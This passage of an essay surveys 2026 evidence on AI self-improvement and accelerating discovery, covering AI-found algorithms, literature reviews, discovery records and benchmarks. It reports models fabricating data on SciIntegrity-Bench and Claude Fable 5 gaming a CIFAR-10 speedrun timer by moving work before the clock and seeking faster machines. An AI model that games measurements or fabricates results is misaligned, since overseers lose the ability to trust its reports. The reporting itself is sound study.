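Here, unlike in the A-Train searches, a leading model made itself cheaper to run. If OpenAI used the saving to run 15% more research agents, the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier implies a gain of at most about one point on the capability index. OpenAI expects the pace of optimization to increase, but it does not report how long successive improvements took.

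### Faster in theory

The most surprising algorithms of 2026 came from AI systems that wrote proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a broad range of new results from an internal model, published on 6 October. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) puts the number at 372 in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI said that most came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Mathematicians had posed many of the problems decades earlier. No evaluator gave the model a score to improve, but Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, confirmed the final answer for some of the results.

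Two of the results concern procedures that computers use constantly, the Fourier transform and the multiplication of large whole numbers. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), has needed on the order of n log n steps for n samples. Multiplying large whole numbers relies on the Fourier transform.

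A faster Fourier transform makes multiplication faster. One way to multiply 1234 by 5678 is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add up the products that belong in the same column, which gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens then gives 7,006,652. For two n-digit numbers, this method takes about n² small multiplications. A Fourier transform turns each number's digits into a form in which the column totals need only one multiplication per position, and a second transform turns the result back. Most of the work is then in computing the transforms.

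OpenAI's multiplication algorithm keeps this plan but changes how it computes the transforms. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains in *What AI math is like* (2026) that it arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions, each with a different prime length, and runs small transforms along all the dimensions at once. The simplest steps of these small transforms line up to form a well-known pattern, the Walsh transform. If there are enough Walsh transforms, the algorithm can combine them partway through and finish the batch in very slightly fewer steps.

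Experts had believed that integer multiplication could not be done asymptotically faster than n log n. Harvey (2026), who set the previous record with Joris van der Hoeven, remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of OpenAI's other results "were at least supposed to be true". OpenAI's new bound has the form n(log n)^(1−ε), and ε was 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55, in the first version. Harvey still calls the improvement enormous, because the advances of the preceding decades had removed only factors that grow much more slowly than any power of log n.

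For the Fourier transform, ε started at 10^−13. People and AI systems then competed to increase it, and the website Big O Speedrun tracked the records. The table shows the most each bound could save on a million samples, assuming the new algorithm's steps take no longer than the old one's.

| Date in 2026 | Bound for the Fourier transform | Largest saving at a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October (OpenAI) | n(log n)^(1 − 0.0000000000001) | 0.00000000003% |
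| 11 October (public contributor) | n(log n)^(1 − 0.00102) | 0.3% |
| November (Yao and Liu) | n(log n)^(1 − 0.00302) | 0.9% |
| 24 November (OpenAI) | about n(log n)^(1/2) | 78% |

The assumption behind the last column is far from true. A bound of this type describes how the number of steps grows with n and leaves out any constant factor. Suppose that an old algorithm takes 5 × n log n steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n√(log n). The new one has the better bound, but it takes fewer steps only when √(log n) is above 200. With logarithms to base 2, n must then exceed 2^40,000, a number with about 12,000 digits. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic" because they are faster only for inputs too large to exist. Vitalik judges that most of the recent AI discoveries are of this type.

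The November record, from *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026), is an extreme example. The proof gets its saving by combining a basic building block with itself 11,640 times. The smallest task in the resulting construction works on an array with at least 21^11,640 dimensions, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and each dimension doubles the array's length.

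Their theorem also counts only arithmetic and basic memory operations, and it assumes exact numbers of any size. Real computers round numbers and spend much of their time moving data. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, makes the same point about OpenAI's 24 November result, which has no implementation or explicit constant. He expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, had already concluded that the October version was "of absolutely no practical value, for now".

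Matrix multiplication matters more to AI, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. OpenAI's October release lowered the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices from about n^2.371 to n^2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would mean about a third as many steps if the constant factors were equal. But the n^2.371 method was also faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice, and AI chips use much simpler methods that take close to n³ steps. So the new bound doesn't speed up the training of any model either.

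These results give a small but unusually clear picture of how ideas get harder to find. In the first five days of the race to improve the Fourier transform, ε increased ten-billion-fold. By November, Yao and Liu, who used OpenAI's Codex throughout, improved on the best earlier certificate by only 0.0000000059 and showed that the underlying circuit could yield almost nothing more. OpenAI then raised ε to about 0.5 with a new approach and proved in the same paper that it can't go higher in the standard model, so this line of improvement is over. On the same day, OpenAI also ended the search for a lower matrix multiplication exponent by proving that 9/4 is the lowest possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected this to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Limits on the exponent don't rule out better constants, which is where AlphaEvolve and Sol made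 their gains.

Understanding the results has taken longer than producing them. Harvey spent two weeks on the multiplication paper with the help of Claude Fable 5.1 and understood only a small part of it, while the model could answer detailed questions about the whole paper within minutes. If AI systems start producing improvements to their own training that are as hard to understand, developers will have to choose between waiting for people to understand them and relying on automatic checks.

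### The missing failures

Case reports show that AI systems can find improvements that experts had missed, and Google and OpenAI use some of these improvements in their main products. Few reports give enough information to work out how often a search succeeds.

Karpathy reported how many attempts failed within one successful search, but not how many other searches failed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a result for every problem they tried, but not the number of failed attempts on each. In 2025, Google DeepMind also gave overall results for AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematics problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in 20%. For Google's own infrastructure, Google DeepMind lists only successes, and OpenAI likewise describes only the inference improvements that worked.

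The missing numbers could change the conclusion. Suppose a company runs ten searches at $50,000 each, and one finds a kernel that saves $200,000 a year. A report on that search alone would show a fourfold return in the first year. But all ten searches cost $500,000, so the company would need two and a half years to break even. The total should also include the cost of experts' time, which may be large, since experts spent months refining problems for AlphaEvolve.

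These reports also don't compare AI's results with what people would have found with the same money. Google comes closest with its claim that AlphaEvolve did months of work on cache rules in two days, but the months are an estimate, because no team of engineers did the same task for comparison. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 is also an advertisement for the model. A growing number of such reports could mean that AI is finding more improvements, that more people are running searches, or only that companies are more eager to write about them.

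## Reviews of the research literature

A literature review draws on the work of many research groups, so it depends less than a case report on what one company chooses to publish. Two large reviews of AI self-improvement came out in 2026. In July, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers posted since 2024 on the preprint archive arXiv. In September, Hao Wu, Qingsong Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, set out what evidence a claim of recursive improvement needs and compared existing studies against it. Both reviews found that AI systems can make useful changes to themselves, but neither found that these changes reliably make progress accelerate.

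### What researchers study

Chen, Wang and Qu first found 871 papers through searches on seven topics, including self-modifying agents and automated research. They then added 379 on topics that these searches had covered poorly, such as methods for evaluating AI output. They categorized most papers by applying keyword rules to the titles and abstracts, and one person corrected errors.

| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
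|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour while in use | Self-Refine: a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it | 393 |
| Its own weights, through training | STaR: a model trains on those of its own worked solutions that reach the right answer | 340 |
| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | BinEval: a model answers many yes-or-no questions about a piece of work instead of giving one overall score | 318 |
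| AI research itself | The AI Scientist: a system proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers | 139 |
| None (theory, limits and safety) | Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far thinking can replace compute | 60 |

STaR's gains stay in the model's weights, whereas Self-Refine's last only until the model finishes its answer. Agents can also save what they learn as written procedures, called skills, for use in later tasks. On the SkillsBench test, human-written skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference.

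Chen, Wang and Qu also classify systems by how much people oversee them. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, automatic feedback selects the changes, while people check the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe systems of the second kind.

The review mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which the system is judged against a fixed external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process of improvement and has no external anchor. This distinction doesn't match the threshold in the growth models. If research agents cut the cost of reaching one fixed test score at an increasing rate, the process would be both bounded and accelerating. The fact that most published work is bounded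 is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research could speed itself up. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that none of the theoretical limits they review caps what bounded improvement could achieve with people setting the direction.

### How reliable the feedback is

Every self-improving system needs a signal that tells it which changes to keep. Chen, Wang and Qu rank these signals from the most reliable to the least:

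1. **Formal proof checkers**, such as Lean, let a system search for as long as it likes without accepting a false proof.
2. **Execution results** come from running a program, for instance to time it or test its output. They are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. **Learned judges** are models that score other models' work. Language models in this role agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour long answers and their own writing.
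4. **The model's own signals** include its confidence and how often it gives the same answer when asked again. They cost the least and are the easiest to game.

Chen, Wang and Qu observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement in the literature use the most reliable feedback. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, both use results from running code. Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to can make their answers worse. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Each revision tended to add less than the one before, and a measure of informational change fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round led to more substantial revisions again.

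*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a direct example of a learned judge failing. Chenyu Zhou trained a model on the verdicts of its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers, so replacing the judge would not have solved the problem.

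Chen, Wang and Qu call the ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Part of it may come from how researchers demonstrate improvement, since an AI system's progress is hard to show on work that nobody can reliably check. A fairer comparison would be to train the same model on the same problems with different kinds of feedback, then grade every version with the same hidden test.

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee sustained improvement either. The review cites work by Lin on training models to write code, with each program graded only as pass or fail. The pass rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward was accurate throughout.

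Most of the algorithmic improvements in the case reports were checked by running the code, but it is much harder to check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. SoundnessBench asked twelve leading models to judge 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, and found that the models were consistently too optimistic. Chen, Wang and Qu add that better checking would solve only half the problem, since a system can receive accurate feedback on a question that no longer matters.

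### Automated research

Some research work is easy to check and some is hard, so automating research has had uneven results. The AI Scientist could take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper for about $15. In ResearchArena, automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Human reviewers, and automated reviewers who also saw the code and data, found these ratings too favourable.

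SciIntegrity-Bench tests honesty by putting models in situations where the only honest response is to admit that they can't complete the task. Across seven models, 34.2% of responses failed. When data was missing, all seven models made up data instead of saying that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Without pressure to finish, they were more likely to disclose this, but they still made up data. Because the benchmark uses situations chosen to tempt a model to cheat, the 34.2% doesn't measure how often AI falsifies ordinary research. But a research loop that runs thousands of experiments will encounter some situations like these, and a made-up result in its records can mislead later experiments.

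The most autonomous system in the review is A-Evolve-Training, which post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of about 4,000. Partway through, it detected that candidates were setting records on its internal score without doing better on the leaderboard, and it began treating a very high internal score as a warning sign.

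Chen, Wang and Qu consider this the closest published work to an AI system that develops AI from start to finish, although people set the objective and the range of changes the system could try. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the system used the leaderboard during its search, so its final score doesn't come from a held-out test. They also report that its developers don't present the result as recursive self-improvement.

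### Has the improver improved?

Wu, Wen and colleagues use three criteria to distinguish a better model from a better way of making models. The first is a gain on the task itself. The second is that the system retains its abilities and the gain carries over to other tasks. The third, which makes improvement recursive, is that the procedure for producing updates gets better. They conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, "in limited settings", improve how they produce later ones. They don't find evidence of improvement that accelerates reliably or continues without limit.

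The third criterion is hard to test because the improver, meaning the procedure that proposes changes, usually evolves along with the system it works on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, early or late, raises A by 0.1 and B by 0.8 on average. If the early version works on A and the later version works on B, the second gain is eight times as large even though the improver is no better. Conversely, a much better improver may achieve less if the system is already close to the highest possible score. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review from November, makes the same point about AI systems that optimize computing infrastructure: a series of performance gains doesn't show that the improver has become more effective.

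Wu, Wen and colleagues propose a direct comparison, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. Researchers give the earlier and later versions of an improver identical copies of one system and the same budget, then compare the results on hidden tasks. The developers of MetaRSI, a system that also revises its own improver, ran such a test. The original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2, which is good evidence that the update made the improver better in that setting. The result may not carry over to other models. In an earlier study of a program called STOP, the revised improver did better with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models.

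Few researchers test whether a later improver outperforms an earlier one when both start from the same point with the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four run this test. The later improver did better in three of these, and the results were mixed in the fourth, the study of STOP. The developers of AIDE², a research agent that rewrites itself, ran the same kind of test and called the result inconclusive.

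A clear win in a swap test is only part of the case for self-sustaining acceleration. Both improvers start from the same system, so the test provides evidence about λ in the growth equation but not about β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. An improver could therefore win every swap test while progress slowed. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and track the resources each new gain requires.

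The two reviews define recursive improvement differently. Wu, Wen and colleagues accept as evidence a system that gets better at making improvements, even if its work is scored on a fixed outside test. Chen, Wang and Qu would often class such cases as bounded. This difference largely explains why the September review reports some limited success at recursive improvement while the July review stresses the obstacles. Both regard the quality of feedback as a central constraint. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), a third review, adds that strong performance on separate parts of AI development rarely combines into reliable improvement of a whole system. The reviews draw on much of the same literature, so their conclusions are less independent than they look. Both large reviews, for example, cover STaR and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

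### What reviews of papers miss

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, affects any review of published work. Suppose that 100 teams test a self-improvement method that does nothing. Five get a good result by luck and publish it, while the other 95 publish nothing. A reviewer who reads every paper on the method will find only successes. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, only one reported that its system failed to deliver the intended improvement, and six reported mixed results. Unpublished failures more likely explain much of this imbalance, though the methods may really work that often. The bias could also reinforce itself, because research agents learn from the published literature and may come to overestimate how well methods work.

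Company secrecy may make the best systems look weaker than they are. The laboratories with the most capable models and the most experiment compute publish only part of their work, and Chen, Wang and Qu note that this hides the most advanced part. If one of these laboratories had a self-improvement loop that was speeding up, the loop might never appear in public papers. Publication bias has the opposite effect, making self-improvement look more dependable than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

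The published studies also vary in quality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if a search tries 99 changes that make no difference, and accepts each one whose noisy score beats the best so far, it will accept about four on average and appear to make progress. Held-out tests and repeated runs guard against this, but only 60% of the 90 studies used fully held-out tests, and 22% checked the results of at least two complete runs. An AI assistant first classified the studies, and the true shares may be lower, since they were 45% and 14% in a smaller sample that people checked.

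Reviews also go out of date quickly. By 17 October 2026, 173 arXiv papers had used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in their title or abstract. Researchers had posted 106 of them since the start of September, too late for the July review to include them.

The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to its effect on AI progress. Chen, Wang and Qu caution that their paper counts partly reflect how they searched, and they suspect that researchers favour topics where experiments are cheap and results are easy to check. A study of how a model revises its answers may need only paid access to the model, while a study of automated research can need a laboratory's worth of chips. The AlphaEvolve paper counts once in such a tally, although the system's discoveries save compute throughout Google, possibly more than hundreds of papers on self-correction have saved together.

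## Public records of discovery over time

Public records kept by the same rules for many years are better evidence of whether discoveries are becoming more frequent. Case reports and literature reviews can't show this, because both depend on what people choose to write up. The records also cover discoveries by people as well as by AI, so a rise in the total doesn't depend on who gets credit.

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discovery over time in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They checked whether the slope of each series changed around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. They found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but seven measures of algorithmic efficiency showed no clear acceleration. AI agents collected and analysed the data,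 and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. The table gives Cunningham and Rush's counts for four sources. The fourth column scales the 2026 figures up to a full year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 (up to) | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11x | 46% |
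| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8x | 42% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5x | 1.3% |

Finds credited to AI make up most of the increase in OpenSSL and cURL, but only a small part of it in Firefox and Microsoft products. Some of the remaining finds may also have involved AI without crediting it. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led companies to spend more on ordinary searches.

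Many of the new finds are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Still, the number of more serious cURL flaws rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026, and 3 of those 14 were credited to AI. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. That gap may narrow, since attackers often take a long time to exploit a flaw.

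### Mathematics

Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Because a paper isn't necessarily a discovery, Cunningham and Rush also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance.

By August, AI had helped to solve three items on these lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. The others were one problem and half of another on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. Mathematicians had solved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. At that rate, about 1.2 solutions would be expected in the first seven and a half months of 2026. The actual number was three, counting the half as a whole and including a third problem solved in the same period. If solutions arrive at random, the chance of three or more without any acceleration is about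 11%.

The evidence from other lists was no stronger. Only four of the 78 problems on a list in computational geometry had been solved since 2010, and none of the solutions was credited to AI. Solutions to Paul Erdős's problems had clearly become more frequent, but their dates are unreliable, and an unexplained increase had already begun in 2024.

The case for acceleration became much stronger in autumn 2026. Between 2000 and August 2026, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, and said it had started work only on 1 September. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November.

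OpenAI's October release added far more. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, including results on Hilbert's sixteenth problem and on an Erdős conjecture about sums of reciprocals. Hilbert posed his list of problems in 1900, and its last dated solution came in 1998. Mathematics has now accelerated more than "somewhat", but hundreds of results published on one day are a single jump in the record, and estimating a new rate would require several more releases.

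### Seven measures of algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and Rush chose seven series with relatively frequent improvements. The table shows the state of each series in August 2026, with the Hutter Prize entry corrected.

| Series | What it measures | Progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | 2.59 to 1.98 seconds in the latest record | The latest record |
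| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a fixed quality | About 700-fold since 2019 | Five contributions |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia | 1.0% to 1.6% per record; none since 2024 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for planning problems | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of similar problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
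| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One small speed patch |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent in the number of steps needed | Down by 0.0024 from the early 2010s to 2024 | None |

The two contests with significant AI contributions, CIFAR-10 and NanoGPT, are also the closest to AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI contributed a fairly small share of the overall gain. Progress became steadier from September 2025 after eight slow months, and Cunningham and Rush can't rule out that contestants used AI without disclosing it.

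Contestants use a single Nvidia A100 chip to train programs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. An early program, listed on Ecosyste.ms, took just under 6.3 seconds. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, cut that time by almost half, and a later version of Jordan's program took 2.59 seconds. An AI system from the company Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds, a good result that cut the time by about 23%, though people had made larger improvements before.

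Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* shows how easily AI entries could distort such a record. Three models each made five attempts to beat Hiverge's program or, when they couldn't, Jordan's. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on Hiverge's version. Claude Fable 5 got the time down to 1.828 seconds by training first on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then 28 × 28, then the full 32 × 32. The early training steps took much less compute, which more than made up for a slightly longer schedule. Contestants had long used this trick on a larger image set, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Opus had listed the same idea in one run but never tried it, on the mistaken premise that Jordan's program already worked that way.

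The automatic timer showed an improvement of about 22% across Fable's runs, but the real gain was 7.6%. Fulcrum found that Fable had moved some preparation to before the clock started. Fable had also resubmitted near-identical programs to try to get a faster machine, and let the chip cool for 60 seconds before a run. The contest had not acknowledged the 1.828-second result when METR published its survey.

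The Hutter Prize rewards people who compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text into less space. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists two records from 2024, so Cunningham and Rush are wrong to say that the leaderboard has not moved since October 2023. *fx2-cmix*, the code for the later record, dates the award to 8 October 2024. *cmix-obias*, a submission from August 2026, builds on another recent entry but is not yet in the prize's table.

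This contest's rules also make it a poor place to look for the effects of modern AI. The program must run on one processor core with less than 10 GB of memory, and its own size counts towards the total. A language model with a billion weights takes up about 2 GB, roughly 18 times the size of the record entry. *hutter prize*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, calls the contest "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". A language model could still help to write a better compressor, but no entrant has reported using one this way.

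Stockfish has the most informative of the flat series. A third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine, so even modest changes in strength are visible. Progress may have sped up with the latest release. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 in more than a year. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more in seven months, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates it to 5 September. That is about 73 points a year, well above the long-run average of 50. The developers credit a new network design and better training methods, and don't mention AI assistance. The faster pace over one short interval could easily be chance, particularly because the developers choose when to release.

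### The matrix multiplication record

One of the seven series, which tracks the matrix multiplication exponent ω (omega), changed completely within two months of the survey. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^ω, and researchers have spent decades lowering the best proved upper bound on ω. The ordinary method gives 3. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which gives log₂ 7, or about 2.807, when applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. The record fell to 2.3755 by 1990 and then almost stopped falling.

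Three days after METR published its survey, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers reformulated a large optimization problem at the core of the existing approach, designed a new algorithm for solving it and used AlphaEvolve to refine that algorithm. This AI-assisted improvement was no larger than earlier ones. OpenAI's record of 2.25, published in October, lowered the exponent by about 750 times as much.

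Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains where the jump came from. For more than three decades, every record had come from refinements of the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. The method starts with an efficient calculation that contains many small matrix products. Some of these products share an index that acts as a row number in one and a column number in another, so they don't fit together into one large product. The laser method discards part of the calculation to separate them. OpenAI's proofs contain a way to combine them instead, with an overhead that becomes negligible as the calculation grows.

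Li shows how much this is worth by applying it to Strassen's own construction, where q sets the size of the small products:

- Laser method: ω ≤ log(((q + 1)³)/4) / log q, which gives 2.479 at q = 5.
- New method: ω ≤ 3 × log(q + 1) / log(2q), which gives 2.322 at q = 3.

Applying one new idea to a construction from the 1980s would have beaten everything that people and AlphaEvolve had achieved by refining the old method. OpenAI improved that result to 2.25 by replacing Strassen's construction with polynomial multiplication. Meanwhile, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) kept refining the old method and improved Dupont and colleagues' figure by 0.00002.

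The series can't accelerate any further. In October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument can't give a bound below 2.25, and in November OpenAI proved that no argument can. The record barely moved for more than 30 years, then fell sharply and reached its floor. The record is the clearest sign that AI can change the pace of algorithmic discovery, even though the new method is too impractical to speed up AI research itself.

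### What a flat line can hide

The lack of a new matrix record before August was very weak evidence against a speedup, because there would probably have been none even if discovery had sped up considerably. The record had improved six times in about 14 years, or once every 28 months on average. If improvements arrive at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in seven and a half months is 77%. If AI had doubled the rate in January, the chance would still be 59%, and at five times the old rate it would be 26%.

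Other series have a different limitation, which is the delay between a discovery and its publication. Gurobi publishes one speed figure a year, so an improvement made in February might not appear until the winter. MIPLIB's maintainers publish new solutions in batches. Entries to the CIFAR-10 contest must be checked before they are acknowledged. January was also an early date to choose, since a model released in the summer can't have affected records set in the spring.

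Cunningham and Rush call their readings of the graphs very loose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* uses a stricter test on measures of AI capability. It fits several curves to part of the data, some with steady growth and some with accelerating growth, and compares how well each predicts the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. The test could work on Stockfish's frequent measurements, but a series with six points in 14 years has too little data to both fit the curves and check their predictions.

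### Why some fields sped up first

Cunningham and Rush suggest four reasons why vulnerability discovery accelerated and optimization did not: spending, how hard the problems are for language models, secrecy, and data quality. They leave a full comparison for later, but the series already provide some evidence on each.

Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model to find and fix security vulnerabilities. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an effort that was large for a public contest but far smaller than that. Its agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and reduced the number of training steps in one version of the contest from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. At an assumed $3 an hour, the chips would have cost $42,000, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's pledge. The result shows that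 these agents could set records, but not what they would have achieved with a hundred times the budget. Spending can't be the whole explanation, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known results on several problems for a few hundred dollars each. Cunningham and Rush find it puzzling that such cheap methods hadn't visibly sped up the public record.

Differences in difficulty fit more of the evidence. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. Chess programming looked much harder in 2025. *YATT*, a post by smatovic on a computer chess forum, quotes a developer who had tried roughly 500 ideas from language models on Stockfish. A few passed the short test games, but none passed the longer ones. On CIFAR-10, two leading models couldn't beat the record, but a newer one could. This suggests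 that a field may show no effect until models can beat its best experts, and then change quickly, as matrix multiplication did.

Part of this difference comes from what each series counts. Every new vulnerability, however minor, adds one to the total, but a record changes only when someone beats the best result so far. An AI system that worked as well as an average expert, but a thousand times as fast, might find hundreds of flaws in neglected software without breaking any records in a contest that experts had worked on for years. The vulnerability counts would overstate its effect on the most difficult research, and the contest records would fail to show its effect on everything else.

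Secrecy could explain the slow public progress in training language models, where companies have a reason to keep their best methods to themselves. Anthropic has also restricted how much its public Fable 5 model helps with frontier language-model development, which may hold back outside contestants. But secrecy is a weak explanation for the series outside AI training, because AI companies have little reason to hide a better chess program, and they published their matrix multiplication results.

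Some of the seven series have poor data. The Hutter Prize date was wrong by a year, and MIPLIB doesn't label submissions well enough to identify those that used AI. But poor data can't explain why Stockfish showed no acceleration up to August, because its data are the best of the seven.

### Scientific papers

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for the same kind of change in scientific papers. With much help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Brand analysed 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers. In the years leading up to June 2026, the number of papers a year in arXiv's artificial intelligence category more than quadrupled. Growth in most other fields sped up only slightly, if at all. More than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioned language models or something closely related, so the largest visible effect of language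 models on science may have been more research about language models.

Researchers who were already publishing before 2020 now put their names on more papers each year. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, most of the increase disappeared. Suppose two pairs of researchers each write one paper a year, then merge into a group of four that writes two. Each person is now named on two papers a year instead of one, although the four of them produce no more than before.

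Papers didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems either. Brand also tested whether mathematicians were using AI to check their work. If they were, proofs should contain fewer of the mistakes that AI can catch. GPT-5.4 agents reviewed 4,800 proofs, and the error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years. The agents may flag some correct steps as errors, but this matters less when comparing years if they do so equally often in each. Many of the errors were simple algebra slips, which suggests that in 2025 plenty of researchers still weren't using AI for a task it could already do.

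Brand thinks the main limits are the price of running leading models, researchers' limited attention and the time they need to change how they work. All three limit what people do with AI, so they would matter less to research that AI systems do themselves. Much of the analysis also stops at 2025, before submissions in combinatorics doubled and OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Repeating the count of theorems and errors for papers from late 2026 would show whether those discoveries reflect a change across mathematics or mainly the work of a few companies.

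## Benchmarks that ask agents to invent learning methods

Public records reflect both an AI system's ability and how much money and attention a field gets. Benchmarks separate the two by giving every agent the same problem and budget. For recursive self-improvement, it matters whether the problem tests engineering or the invention of methods. Engineering improves results on one particular model or dataset, for instance by cleaning the data, fixing bugs or tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Inventing a method means changing how models learn in a way that also works for other models and datasets. If an agent invents a better optimizer, other teams can use it directly, whereas they would have to repeat the search for a good learning rate on their own models.

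Agents are already good at engineering. *Frontis-MA1* describes a 35-billion-parameter model that won medals at an average rate of 71% on a short version of MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle data-science contests. But an agent free to edit everything may still do only engineering. Karpathy's autoresearch let its agent rewrite both the network and the optimizer. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled comparison in which the agent's edits amounted largely to hyperparameter search, and standard search algorithms did better.

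### Rewriting a training algorithm

Chi and colleagues released AI4AI-Bench in August 2026 to measure whether agents can improve training algorithms themselves. It contains 10 frozen research codebases, each with a different kind of algorithm. One trains a small language model to write code, another teaches a model the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and another makes a model forget specific information. An attempt goes like this:

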